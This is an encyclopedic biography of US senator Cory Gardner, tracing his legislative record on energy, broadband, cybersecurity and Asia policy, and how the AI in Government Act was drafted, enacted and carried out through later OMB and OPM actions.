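# Cory Gardner: Colorado legislator, US senator and technology policymaker

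## From the Colorado legislature to the US Senate, 2005–2014

Cory Gardner (born 22 August 1974) is an American lawyer and Republican politician. After five years in the Colorado legislature, he represented the state in the US House from 2011 to 2015 and in the US Senate from 2015 to 2021. Since September 2025 he has been president and chief executive of NCTA – The Internet and Television Association, which lobbies in Washington for cable broadband operators and television programmers.

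Gardner's technology record is of interest because he has worked on the subject in both government and industry. As a senator, he cosponsored the AI in Government Act, a law on how federal agencies adopt and govern artificial intelligence. He now argues for a national AI policy as the paid representative of an industry with a stake in it. His employer, NCTA, says in its profile *Hon. Cory Gardner* that he is a leader on technology and telecommunications who worked to speed broadband access in rural America. The evidence for this is fairly limited for the years before 2015. Early in his career he focused more on energy than technology, and he did not join the House subcommittee on telecommunications until 2013.

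### Yuma, law school and the Colorado House

Gardner grew up in Yuma, a small town on Colorado's Eastern Plains, where his family owned a farm-equipment dealership for more than a century. He swept the floors there and later kept the books, according to his congressional office's *Biography*. At Colorado State University he studied political science and switched from the Democratic to the Republican Party. He earned a law degree from the University of Colorado in 2001. He also worked as a spokesman for the National Corn Growers Association. From 2002 to 2005 he was general counsel and legislative director to Wayne Allard, a Republican senator from Colorado, and ran Allard's work on bills.

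Gardner joined the Colorado House of Representatives in June 2005 by appointment to a vacant seat, and District 63 voters elected him to a full term in 2006. Vote Smart, which compiles politicians' records, lists him from 2007 to 2011 as minority whip, the member who rounds up votes for the smaller party.

In 2006 Gardner proposed a state rainy-day fund, a reserve for use in future downturns. The money would have come from Referendum C, a ballot measure that let the state exceed its revenue caps for five years. Gardner firmly opposed tax increases, and the fund required none because it would have set aside money the state was already collecting.

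The other proposal became law as the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Creation of the Clean Energy Development Authority* (2007). It set up the Colorado Clean Energy Development Authority, a public body to help finance clean-energy projects, including the transmission lines that carry wind and solar power to cities. Richard Williamson reported a plan to build such lines with $100 million of revenue bonds, which the issuer repays from the income of whatever it builds. Wyoming's equivalent body could sell up to $1 billion of bonds. Governor Bill Ritter, a Democrat, predicted that the Colorado measure would solve one of the biggest problems in clean energy.

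The authority never financed anything. Tom Plant, who oversaw it until 2011 as head of the Governor's Energy Office, told the Associated Press in CBS News' *Senate Candidate Gardner Touts A Failed Measure* that Gardner had acted in good faith, but that the way the law funded the authority meant it could never issue bonds. It had no employees, and its board met about once a year to tell the legislature that it had made no progress. Some short biographies of Gardner still state that the authority issued bonds, which Plant's account rules out. In a 2012 version of the Office of Congressman Cory Gardner's *Biography*, Gardner's own staff credited the authority with "millions of dollars of economic development" without naming a project. They had removed the line by 2014.

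The Colorado General Assembly abolished the authority in 2012 through *Concerning the Reorganization of the Governor's Energy Office* (2012). Jon Becker, who had taken over Gardner's District 63 seat, sponsored the bill in the state House. Members of both parties voted for the repeal, as Colorado Public Radio reported in *Senate Candidate Cory Gardner Touts Failed Environmental Policy* (2014).

### The US House, and how a bill becomes law

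By then Gardner was in Washington, having beaten Betsy Markey, the Democratic incumbent in Colorado's 4th congressional district, by 52% to 41% in November 2010. Redistricting then removed Fort Collins and the rest of Larimer County from the district, which helped him, and in 2012 he beat the Democrat Brandon Shaffer by 59% to 37%.

The House passed Gardner's first bill in June 2011. It would have sped up air-quality permits for companies drilling off Alaska, and his office claimed it would create more than 50,000 jobs. Members often say they have "passed" a bill at this point, though only one chamber has voted for it.

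The member who introduces a bill is its sponsor. Other members may add their names as cosponsors, which shows support but gives them no special control over the text. The chamber's leadership refers the bill to the committee that handles its subject. That committee can hold hearings, amend the bill and send it to the full chamber for a vote, or it can take no action, as happens with most bills. The House and the Senate must both pass identical text before the president can sign it.

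Floor time is scarce, and many small bills never get their own vote. But Congress must pass spending laws to keep federal agencies open, and negotiators often insert the text of smaller bills into them. Members then vote on the whole package, and the smaller bill becomes law under the larger law's number. The AI in Government Act became law this way in December 2020. Someone who looks up the original bill by number may therefore conclude that it died in committee.

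Gardner sat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles telecommunications bills, from his first term. He served on its Communications and Technology subcommittee, which dealt with broadband, only in 2013 and 2014, his last two years before the Senate. In 2011 and 2012 his subcommittees were Energy and Power, Environment and Economy, and Oversight and Investigations, and the 2012 roster on the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Communications and Technology* page does not include him. The Office of Congressman Cory Gardner's *Gardner receives subcommittee assignments of 113th Congress* lists his subcommittees for 2013 and 2014 as Communications and Technology, Energy and Power, and Oversight and Investigations.

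### The EAGLE-Net dispute

His most visible work there concerned EAGLE-Net, a Colorado intergovernmental body that had won a federal grant of about $100 million in September 2010 to connect 234 schools, libraries and similar institutions across the state to high-speed internet. The money came from the 2009 economic stimulus law, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, managed the grant. Gardner began to hear complaints from rural telephone companies in the autumn of 2012, according to KUNC's *Broadband On The Rural Plains Draws Republican Scrutiny* (2013).

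They objected to overbuilding, the laying of new cable where a company already has some. A thinly populated area may have only a few large customers, such as the school and the library. A subsidized network that signs them up can take away the income a private company was using to pay for its own lines. Defenders of these projects answered that Colorado's schools badly needed better connections. Diana DeGette, a Democrat from Denver, submitted a chart that put the share of schools with broadband faster than 50 megabits per second at 75% in North Carolina and 4% in Colorado.

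Gardner wrote to NTIA and called its reply inadequate, according to the Office of Congressman Cory Gardner's *NTIA dodges Gardner's questions on EAGLE-Net*. By then the agency had suspended EAGLE-Net's grant. He raised the matter again at a hearing on 27 February 2013, transcribed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Is the Broadband Stimulus Working?* (2014). PC Telecom had told him that EAGLE-Net had duplicated nearly all of the company's fiber in Colorado. Another company, Blanca, said it had offered terms that would have saved an estimated $20 million. Citing the *Denver Post*, Gardner added that the project had tied up $96 million of its grant but connected only a quarter of the institutions it was supposed to reach.

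Gardner asked one witness, NTIA head Lawrence Strickling, whether EAGLE-Net was laying fiber where fiber already existed. "That's not necessarily overbuilding," Strickling replied, according to KUNC's *Gardner Hammers Agency Tasked with Broadband Oversight* (2013). He attributed the suspension to EAGLE-Net's switching part of its route from microwave links to fiber, which carries more data, and failing to meet the environmental permit requirements. The suspension is thus poor evidence of overbuilding, though Gardner's figures on cost and progress were damaging without it. Gardner's evidence of duplication came largely from companies that stood to lose customers.

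Other Coloradans in Congress were less critical. A spokesman for Senator Mark Udall, a Democrat, told BizWest (*Lawmakers allege EAGLE-Net waste*, 2013) that some of the construction choices raised fair questions, but that EAGLE-Net had to be part of the solution in a state ranked 42nd for broadband connectivity. Gardner said he might ask for a federal audit. By January 2014 the Commerce Department's inspector general was planning one, according to correspondence with Gardner and two colleagues that the inspector general's office has published.

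Next TV's *Reps. Walden, Murphy Seek EAGLE-Net Documents, Answers* noted at the time that cable operators were among those who accused EAGLE-Net of overbuilding. Gardner was defending small rural companies in his district, and nothing here suggests that he was acting for the cable industry. Still, his 2013 position that public money should not pay for a rival to an existing private network suited the companies whose association he now runs.

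He was less involved in wider telecommunications law in these years. In January 2014 he attended the subcommittee's hearing on rewriting the Communications Act, the basic federal statute on telephone, broadcasting and cable services, where former heads of the Federal Communications Commission testified. *#CommActUpdate* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2014) is the transcript of the hearing.

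### The 2014 Senate race

Later that year Gardner ran against Udall for the Senate. He won 73% of the delegates' votes at the Republican state assembly in April, which kept his rivals off the primary ballot. He mainly attacked Udall by tying him to President Barack Obama. "You have voted 99 percent of the time with Barack Obama," he told Udall, as quoted in The Colorado Independent's *Gardner builds lead that may be insurmountable*. He also made the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, a centerpiece of the campaign. Control of the Senate was at stake, and outside groups spent heavily. Influence Explorer's *Real-Time Federal Campaign Finance* (2016) puts outside spending against Udall at $21.9 million, more than the $12.5 million Gardner's own campaign spent.

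Gardner's position on abortion caused him the most trouble. In Colorado, he had backed the idea of a "personhood" measure, which gives a fertilized egg the legal rights of a person. Such a measure would ban abortion and could also ban forms of birth control that may act after fertilization. During the campaign, Gardner dropped his support for the state measure because it might restrict contraception, and said he had listened to voters. He conceded that people might accuse him of flip-flopping to appeal to a statewide electorate. He also called for pharmacies to sell the contraceptive pill without a prescription.

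Fact-checkers objected that the reversal was only partial. Eight months before he announced it, Gardner had cosponsored the federal Life at Conception Act, which would extend the constitutional right to life to the "preborn" from the "moment of fertilization." That wording raised the same doubt about birth control that he now gave as his reason for rejecting the Colorado measure. He could have asked to have his name taken off the bill, but his campaign told the fact-checkers that he was keeping it there. A spokesman said that the bill only stated that life begins at conception and would not change contraception law. The objection seems sound, because the campaign offered little beyond assertion to explain why the language would be harmless in a federal bill if it endangered contraception in a state measure. Colorado voters rejected that year's personhood measure, Amendment 67, on the day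 they elected Gardner, according to KVNF's *Colorado 2014 Election Results* (2014).

Gardner also drew criticism over the clean energy authority. In a September advertisement, standing among sunflowers and wind turbines, he said he had co-written a law "to launch our state's green energy industry." Brandon Rittiman of the Denver station 9News rated the claim "overstated." The campaign replied that Gardner had described a law written *to* launch the industry and had never said that it did so. *It depends upon what the meaning of the word "to" is* (2014), in The Colorado Independent, mocked this defense. The advertisement did have some basis in his record, since he supported tax incentives for wind power and, in the House, had opposed Republican attempts to strip funding from the Energy Department's office for renewable energy.

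On 4 November 2014 Gardner beat Udall by 983,891 votes to 944,203, a margin of 39,688, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *2014 General Election Results*. The FEC's *Official Election Results for United States Senate* gives the shares as 48.20% and 46.26%. Larger margins also circulate because journalists published totals before counting had finished. At 5 a.m. on 5 November, The Colorado Independent's *By the Numbers* (2014) had Gardner ahead by 903,570 to 814,642, or almost 89,000 votes. The ballots counted after that favored Udall by about 130,000 to 80,000. Gardner lost Denver by more than 100,000 votes and carried his home county, Yuma, by 3,678 to 512.

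## Technology and Asia policy in the Senate, 2015–2020

Gardner entered the Senate in January 2015, when Republicans took control. The majority party chairs every committee and subcommittee, so even a new senator could soon run hearings. He sat on the Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee, which writes telecommunications law and oversees several federal science agencies. He also sat on Energy and Natural Resources, which covers public lands and energy supply. His energy work sometimes overlapped with technology. In 2018 he and Michael Bennet, Colorado's Democratic senator, introduced bills to have the Energy Department look for weaknesses in the power grid that hackers could exploit, and to give states $90 million for energy security plans.

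Gardner chaired the Foreign Relations Committee's subcommittee on East Asia, the Pacific and international cybersecurity policy. As chairman, he picked the subjects and witnesses for hearings, but the full committee voted on bills. Cybersecurity was new to the subcommittee, and few colleagues took an interest at first. Only Gardner and Ben Cardin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, came to the first cyber hearing, according to Nextgov's *The Government Is Trying to Get Serious About Cyber* (2015).

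The two then wrote an amendment to the 2016 spending package that required the State Department to produce an international cyberspace strategy. The department released it before a second hearing a year later, according to the U.S. Senate transcript. Gardner also championed a select committee on cybersecurity, which would have brought together senators who handled the subject on different committees, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The Senate never created the committee.

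From 2017 to 2019 Gardner chaired the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which recruits and raises money for the party's Senate candidates. The post put him in the party leadership but gave him no control over legislation. Republicans gained a net two Senate seats in the 2018 elections.

### The American Innovation and Competitiveness Act

Gardner's main science law was the American Innovation and Competitiveness Act, which he sponsored in 2016 and wrote with Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. It updated the America COMPETES Acts of 2007 and 2010, which set policy for federal research. Most of it concerns the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. It also covers the White House science office. Unlike the earlier acts, it does not cover the Energy Department's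 research office. Lawmakers had moved those provisions into a separate energy bill, as Ambrose (2016) explained in *In Surprise Move, House Sends America COMPETES Act Successor to President*.

The House's earlier version, from 2015, angered scientists. Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the House science committee, wanted NSF to certify that every project it funded was in the "national interest." His bill also set spending levels for geoscience and social science more than $100 million below the previous year's. The House passed it on a party-line vote, and the Senate never took it up.

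Gardner and Peters held three roundtables with research leaders and wrote a bill both parties could support. It kept the two tests NSF already applied to grant proposals: intellectual merit (the work's scientific promise) and broader impacts (its benefit to society). The final law, U.S. Congress' *American Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (2017), preserves both. Smith won a mention of the national interest and a revised list of goals under broader impacts, such as "supporting the national defense of the United States." NSF must also justify the spending in each public notice of a grant and describe the research goals in language non-specialists can follow. Smith said that this preserved the intent of his own bill, but the Senate prevailed on the point scientists cared about most, because the law added no third test.

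Many of the other changes were administrative. The act set up a working group to cut paperwork for researchers and raised the threshold for simplified purchases by some federally funded institutions from $3,000 to $10,000. It required NSF to estimate the lifetime cost of proposed major facilities. It also told NIST to work on quantum-resistant cryptography, meaning encryption that a future quantum computer could not break. NIST had already begun that project, and it published its first finished standards in 2024.

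The act contains no funding levels. The original bill authorized funding increases for NSF and NIST, but at least one senator objected to endorsing more spending without a way to pay for it. The sponsors needed unanimous consent, under which a single objection can block a bill, so they removed the figures. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, called this "a missed opportunity" to show how much the country valued research.

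The Senate passed the American Innovation and Competitiveness Act on 10 December 2016, after the House had left for the year, and many assumed the bill was dead. The House then approved it without objection on 16 December, and President Obama signed it on 6 January 2017. In *House Approves Gardner-Peters American Innovation and Competitiveness Act*, Gardner said the act had "made science bipartisan again," a line he borrowed from Kelvin Droegemeier, a former vice chair of NSF's governing board. The University of Colorado's *America COMPETES Becomes Law* credits the act's passage largely to Gardner. The university had an interest in federal research and in good relations with its senator, but his role as sponsor supports the claim.

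### The Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act

The internet of things consists of physical objects with network connections, such as security cameras, thermostats and industrial sensors. Many are cheap, and their makers may never fix flaws found after the sale. Attackers can take over thousands at once and use them to flood a website with traffic, as they did in 2016 with the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked cameras and routers. An intruder can also use a single insecure device to get into an office network.

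Gardner and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, first proposed security rules for internet-connected devices in 2017. Warner sponsored the Senate bill and Gardner was its leading Republican cosponsor, although Inside Privacy's *Congress Passes IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020* lists both as sponsors. The House companion bill became law. Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it, and Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, helped lead it. Kelly thanked both senators during the House debate (Congressional Record, 2020).

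Congress applied the rules only to devices that federal agencies own or control. Hurd argued for them by citing taxpayers' money and the safety of government networks. Such a bill is also easier to pass because it sets conditions on the government's own purchases without regulating what companies sell to everyone else. Warner had a larger aim, to "harness the purchasing power of the federal government." A company that must secure a camera for a federal contract may find it cheaper to sell the same camera to everyone than to make two versions.

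U.S. Congress' *Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020* (2020) first gave NIST 90 days to publish standards and guidelines, including minimum security requirements. These had to consider secure development, identity management (control over who or what may connect), patching and configuration. Congress left the technical detail to specialists, who must review it at least every five years.

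The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues binding management instructions to federal agencies, then had 180 days to check agencies' security policies against the NIST standards and correct any that fell short. National security systems are exempt from this step. NIST also had to write guidelines on how agencies and their contractors should receive reports of security flaws and share information about fixes.

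The last step, a ban, took effect two years after enactment. An agency may not buy or use a device, or renew a contract for one, if the agency's chief information officer finds that the device would prevent it from meeting the standards. The ban covers even small purchases that are exempt from many other procurement rules. An agency can waive the ban for national security or research, or if it has secured the device by another effective method. Congress's auditors must report on these waivers every two years for the first six years.

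Much therefore depends on how carefully each agency reviews its contracts. The act does not require manufacturers to certify their products, and the ban applies only after an official has found a problem. The effect on the wider market is also uncertain. *Congress passes new IoT cybersecurity law*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggested that the act could lead to a more uniform standard across the private sector. Tollossa, in *The New Federal IoT Security Law*, saw "little immediate impact" and thought state laws more consequential. California's, for example, already covered devices sold to consumers. The purchasing argument is strongest for products that agencies and households both buy, and weak for products such as a cheap baby monitor whose maker has no federal customers.

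The House passed the bill by voice vote on 14 September 2020, the same day as the AI in Government Act. The Senate followed by unanimous consent on 17 November, and President Trump signed it on 4 December, according to the Social Security Administration's *President Signs H.R. 1668* (2020). By then Gardner had lost re-election and had a month left in office.

### North Korea and China

Gardner's first major foreign policy law, which tightened sanctions on North Korea, also dealt partly with cyberattacks. He introduced his bill in October 2015. Congressional Research Service's *North Korea* (2016) compared it with two earlier bills, one by the Democratic senator Robert Menendez and one by the Republican congressman Ed Royce. The House passed Royce's bill by 418 to 2 in January 2016. Gardner and Menendez then worked together on a Senate version, which passed unanimously on 10 February, according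 to a press release that Jubilee Campaign (2016) reposted. The final law has the number of Royce's bill and the title of Gardner's.

The *North Korea Sanctions and Policy Enhancement Act of 2016* limits the president's discretion. It requires the president to designate anyone whom the president determines to have knowingly taken part in certain conduct, such as supplying weapons technology or luxury goods to North Korea, laundering money for its government or carrying out significant cyberattacks on its behalf. Federal agencies may not buy from a designated person, and the government may refuse that person a visa.

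The act also requires the president to report regularly to Congress on who is responsible for cyberattacks against the United States, and to designate anyone identified in those reports who knowingly carried out significant attacks for North Korea. This makes inaction more visible, but the president still decides whether the evidence is sufficient and may grant renewable waivers on grounds such as national security or humanitarian need.

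At a hearing on state-sponsored cyber threats in June 2017, Gardner complained that the government had designated only a handful of North Koreans after the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, even though successive administrations had the legal power to do more. He also criticized the country's international cyberspace strategy, by then more than six years old, saying that "in technology terms, it is a fossil," according to the U.S. Senate transcript.

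Gardner's broadest Asia law was the *Asia Reassurance Initiative Act of 2018* (U.S. Congress, 2018), which he introduced in April 2018 with Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. Trump signed it on 31 December that year. It was meant to assure allies that the United States would stay engaged in the region as China grew stronger. The act authorizes $1.5 billion a year from 2019 to 2023 for diplomacy, military aid to partners and related programs. It authorizes another $100 million a year for cooperation against cyber threats. The act only permits this spending, and Congress must provide the money in separate laws.

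The act backs regular arms sales to Taiwan and visits there by senior American officials. On technology, it calls for stronger action against the theft of commercial secrets by hacking and requires yearly reports on the problem, with particular attention to China. It also requires the secretary of state to justify to Congress any decision to lift sanctions on North Korea. Many provisions state only a "sense of Congress," a formal opinion with no legal force, or what the president "should" do.

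In a Congressional Research Service report, *The Asia Reassurance Initiative Act (ARIA) of 2018*, Martin, Dolven, Lawrence and colleagues (2019) judged that the act's main effect would probably be "mostly symbolic." When Trump signed the act, he issued a statement reserving the president's authority over foreign affairs. His administration's next budget requested money for some of the act's programs, but in too little detail to compare with the authorized amounts. Taiwan's foreign ministry welcomed the act, while China's said that it "grossly interferes in China's internal affairs." Many observers saw the act as a sign that Congress was uneasy about Trump's treatment of allies.

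Gardner promoted the bill at the first of three hearings he chaired in 2018, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published as *The China Challenge* (2020). The hearings covered economic coercion, military development and human rights. None was specifically about Chinese technology, but it came up at the July hearing on coercion. Dan Blumenthal of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, testified that China stole trade secrets, subsidized state companies and lured talent away from Taiwan's leading technology firms. He recommended shutting the worst offenders out of the American market.

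### Votes on internet regulation

Gardner's two most disputed technology votes concerned broadband companies. In October 2016 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules that would have required internet providers to get customers' permission before using or sharing sensitive data such as their browsing history. On 23 March 2017 the Senate voted 50 to 48 to repeal them. Gardner and the other 49 senators who voted for repeal were all Republicans.

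Republicans argued that the rules were unfair because the Federal Trade Commission applied looser ones to websites such as Google and Facebook, which also profit from personal data. Critics replied that people can avoid a website more easily than their internet provider, which can see every site they visit. Many Americans had only one or two fast providers available. Congress also repealed the rules through a procedure that bars an agency from issuing substantially the same rule again without new legislation. The argument about unequal treatment had some merit, but it equally supported stricter rules for websites, and repeal left customers with less protection.

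Gardner also voted against restoring federal rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike and not block it, slow it or charge websites for faster delivery. The FCC had adopted strong rules in 2015 and repealed them in December 2017. On 16 May 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to restore them, with three Republicans joining the Democrats, but the House never took up the measure.

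Most Republicans objected more to the legal basis for net neutrality than to the principle. The 2015 rules placed broadband under a part of the Communications Act written for telephone monopolies. Opponents said this would discourage investment in networks, and they wanted Congress to write a new law instead. Supporters answered that Congress had failed to do so for years, and that without the rules a cable company could meanwhile favor its own video service over a competitor's.

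Both votes suited the cable companies that Gardner now represents. But nearly all Senate Republicans voted the same way, so the votes are weak evidence that he was especially sympathetic to the industry.

Gardner voted for tighter limits on the government's access to people's browsing history than on internet providers' use of it. In May 2020 he supported an amendment by Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, to make investigators get a warrant before collecting Americans' browsing and search histories under the Patriot Act, the main surveillance law passed after the September 2001 attacks. A warrant requires probable cause, while the law required only that the records be relevant to an investigation. Opponents said the change would hamper national security investigations. The amendment got 59 votes, one short of the 60 it needed.

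### Bipartisanship rankings

An index from the Lugar Center, a Washington policy institute, and Georgetown University's McCourt School ranked Gardner the fifth most bipartisan senator of the 2017–2019 Congress and the fourth most bipartisan of the next. It measures how often a member's bills attract cosponsors from the other party and how often the member cosponsors the other party's bills. Gardner's main bills had Democratic partners, and GovTrack, which monitors Congress, found that 41% of the 157 bills he cosponsored in 2017 came from non-Republicans.

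Gardner's high rank on the index is good evidence that he worked with Democrats on legislation, but it does not show that he was a centrist. The index does not count votes, so a senator can rank near the top while siding with his party on almost every contested question. Gardner voted with Trump's position 89% of the time. The index also does not account for how much a bill would do or whether it passes.

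## The AI in Government Act and its results, 2018–2026

Gardner's main work on artificial intelligence as a senator was the AI in Government Act, which deals with the government's own use of AI and does not regulate private companies. The act required the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings, purchasing and shared technology services for other agencies, to run an advisory center. It required OMB to write guidance for agencies. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets job classifications and hiring rules for federal civilian staff, had to define AI jobs and forecast how many people agencies would need to fill them.

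### Gardner's part in the bill

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the first version of the bill on 26 September 2018. LegiScan's *AI in Government Act of 2018* (2018) lists three other senators after him: Gardner, the Ohio Republican Rob Portman and the California Democrat Kamala Harris. Some accounts gave Gardner a larger role. The news site Ripon Advance reported that he had introduced the bill, and an Intel executive called it "sponsored by Senators Gardner and Schatz." The text of the next version, U.S. Congress' *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2019), names Schatz as the sponsor and Gardner first among the cosponsors. Gardner was an original cosponsor, meaning he signed on to the bill the day Schatz introduced it.

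The bill went to the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, whose members included Portman and Gary Peters but not Gardner. Peters had been Gardner's partner on the 2016 research act and joined the AI bill as an original cosponsor in 2019. Gardner could promote the bill and help find Republican votes, but other senators controlled what happened to it in committee.

In 2018, Gardner said, "While C-3PO isn't yet a reality in today's world, artificial intelligence certainly is," referring to the *Star Wars* robot. He said the bill would bring agencies, industry and others together to discuss how the government should adopt AI. In a September 2020 statement archived by Vote Smart, he said AI offered "enormous opportunities" but also posed "serious challenges." The rest repeated his 2018 remarks word for word. He did not name a particular challenge in either statement, so they are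 weak evidence of his views on bias, privacy or any other risk.

The bill had support from industry and civil liberties advocates. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, listed endorsements from Microsoft, Intel, the technology trade groups BSA and the Internet Association, and several think tanks, including the R Street Institute and the Niskanen Center. Technology companies stood to gain if agencies bought more AI. Intel argued that AI would cut waste and save taxpayers money. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also endorsed the bill. Its vice president for policy, Chris Calabrese, hoped that agencies would think carefully about their own uses of AI and avoid "pitfalls like bias in automated decisions."

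### How the text changed

The 2018 bill would have created an Emerging Technology Policy Lab within GSA to promote uses of new technology in the public interest and do original research on federal AI policy. It also included an advisory board, an OMB strategy for investing in AI and an early form of OPM's duties. The bill died in committee.

Schatz tried again on 8 May 2019 with a bill that replaced the lab with an AI Center of Excellence. The committee approved it that November and sent a rewritten text to the full Senate on 1 June 2020. The House passed its own version on 14 September 2020 without a recorded vote. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, had introduced the House bill with the Republican Mark Meadows. Congress put the House text, almost unchanged, into a year-end spending package that became law on 27 December 2020, weeks after Gardner lost his seat.

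The three later texts differ as follows.

| | 2019, as introduced | June 2020, as reported | December 2020, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA center | Office, for 5 years | Office, for 10 years | Program, for 5 years |
| Advisory board | 17 members | None | None |
| OMB guidance | No deadline | 270 days, after a public draft | 270 days, after a public draft |
| Agency plans | Yearly updates, with public hearings | One plan, no hearings | New plan after each OMB update, no hearings |
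| OPM job series | 180 days | 1 year | 18 months |
| Account of the center's work to Congress | Annual report | Annual briefing | None |

Most of the provisions removed from the bill concerned outside scrutiny. The advisory board, chaired by OMB's director, would have had four seats for industry, two for universities and two for groups working on civil liberties, privacy and civil rights. The 2019 bill also required the center to study how federal AI might affect people's rights. The committee cut the board, the hearings and the study. The House text then dropped the annual briefing and the center's power to hire temporary staff, so GSA had to rely mainly on its own employees and people borrowed from other agencies.

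In return, the bill gained deadlines and other requirements. The 2019 version required OMB to issue guidance but set no date. The enacted law sets one, requires OMB to let the public comment on a draft, and requires agencies that use no AI to state that in writing.

The enacted law also omits the word "privacy." The June 2020 text required OMB to recommend ways to remove barriers to AI while protecting "civil liberties, privacy, civil rights, and economic and national security," and the enacted sentence is otherwise the same. In the House debate, published as the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), McNerney said that agencies' plans must address privacy, although the bill he was describing did not mention it. The omission had little practical effect because OMB's later guidance covers privacy.

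As the spending package neared passage, the sponsors announced the bill's success in *Schatz, Gardner, Portman, Peters, Klobuchar Bill To Improve Federal Government's Use*, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office. They said the bill would establish an advisory board, conduct original research and have OMB write an investment strategy. The enacted law does none of these things. The list matches the one the senators had issued for the 2018 bill, so their staff probably reused it. Gardner's name is in the headline, but the announcement quotes only Schatz, Portman and Peters.

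Speaking in the House, McNerney had thanked Portman, Harris and Gardner for their leadership on the bill in the Senate. This supports the view that Gardner did more than put his name to the bill, although such thanks are customary. The final wording came from the House, and the available record does not show which provisions, if any, Gardner wrote.

### What the law requires

The enacted text, reprinted in a note to *Responsibility of Director* in the U.S. Code, gives the AI Center of Excellence an advisory role with no power over other agencies. The center had to bring together officials, companies, universities and nonprofit groups to discuss developments in AI, and to publish information about agencies' AI projects. It also had to advise agencies on buying and using AI, help them apply federal data policies, and advise OMB and the White House science office on policy. A sunset clause limited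 the center to five years unless Congress renewed it.

OMB had 270 days, until 23 September 2021, to send every agency a memorandum on acquiring and using AI. The memo had to do four things:

- say which officials are responsible for managing AI;
- recommend ways to remove barriers to its use while protecting civil liberties, civil rights, and economic and national security;
- identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects, including ways to identify the data used to train and run a system;
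- provide a template for agencies' own plans.

Each agency then has 180 days to publish a plan for following the memo. OMB must update the memo within two years and every two years after that for ten years, and agencies must publish new plans after each update. This part of the law has no five-year sunset clause.

OPM had 18 months, until June 2022, to identify the skills AI work requires and create an occupational series for it or update an existing one. An occupational series is a job category, such as "economist," that agencies use to advertise posts, set qualifications and count staff. OPM also had to estimate how many AI employees each agency had and forecast how many it would need in two and five years.

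The act sets no penalty for missing any of these dates.

### OMB's guidance

OMB missed its deadline by about two and a half years. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the government's progress in December 2023, OMB had still not issued the guidance, so the agencies could not write their plans. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that 20 of 23 major civilian agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, about 200 of which were in operation.

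OMB still had not issued the overdue memo when Congress added to its assignment in the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022. The act specified what OMB should consider when writing the memo, including the advice of privacy and civil rights experts. It also required agencies to list their uses of AI publicly and required OMB to make sure that AI contracts matched the guidance.

OMB finally issued the memo, M-24-10, in March 2024. Five months earlier, President Joe Biden had signed a broad executive order on AI that set its own deadlines for OMB. The timing suggests that the order did more to produce the guidance than the act had in three years. GAO judged in May 2024 that OMB had met most of the act's requirements but had not given agencies the template for their plans.

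President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and had OMB revise the memo. OMB's director, Vought (2025), issued the replacement, M-25-21, titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It puts more emphasis on speed and on buying American AI, but MeriTalk found that it closely followed the Biden guidance and kept the requirement for each agency to have a chief AI officer. *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, an analysis from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, makes the same point.

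M-25-21 sets its strictest rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, including those on privacy and civil rights. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the minimum practices, and must stop using any system that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Small pilot projects can be exempt, and the rules do not cover intelligence agencies or AI in national security systems.

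These rules go well beyond the AI in Government Act, which directed OMB only to "identify best practices" on discrimination and did not require agencies to test anything. OMB could therefore weaken or remove the testing rules in a later update and still comply with the act. But the act does require OMB to issue some guidance, and because that duty is in a statute, it survived the change of president, whereas Biden's executive order lasted 15 months. Vought's memo states that the act "required the issuance of this memorandum" and cites it again when ordering agencies to publish plans.

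Agencies have begun to publish the plans. GSA's plan, in Whitman's *AI strategies and compliance plan* (2025), accompanies an AI strategy dated 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memo. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives 3 April 2027 as the deadline for OMB's next update. The auditors expect the updates to continue until 2037, while Vought requires agencies to write plans until 2036.

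As of late 2026, M-25-21 appears to still be in force. In December 2025, OMB added a narrower memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on contracts for large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. It carries out a July 2025 executive order that directs agencies to buy models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

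### OPM and the AI job series

OPM's record is worse. In February 2024, about 20 months after the deadline, it was still surveying federal employees to confirm which skills AI work requires, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue*. OPM said it had completed the staffing estimates and forecasts, but GAO had seen no documents showing this in its 2023 review. By May 2024, GAO accepted that both existed.

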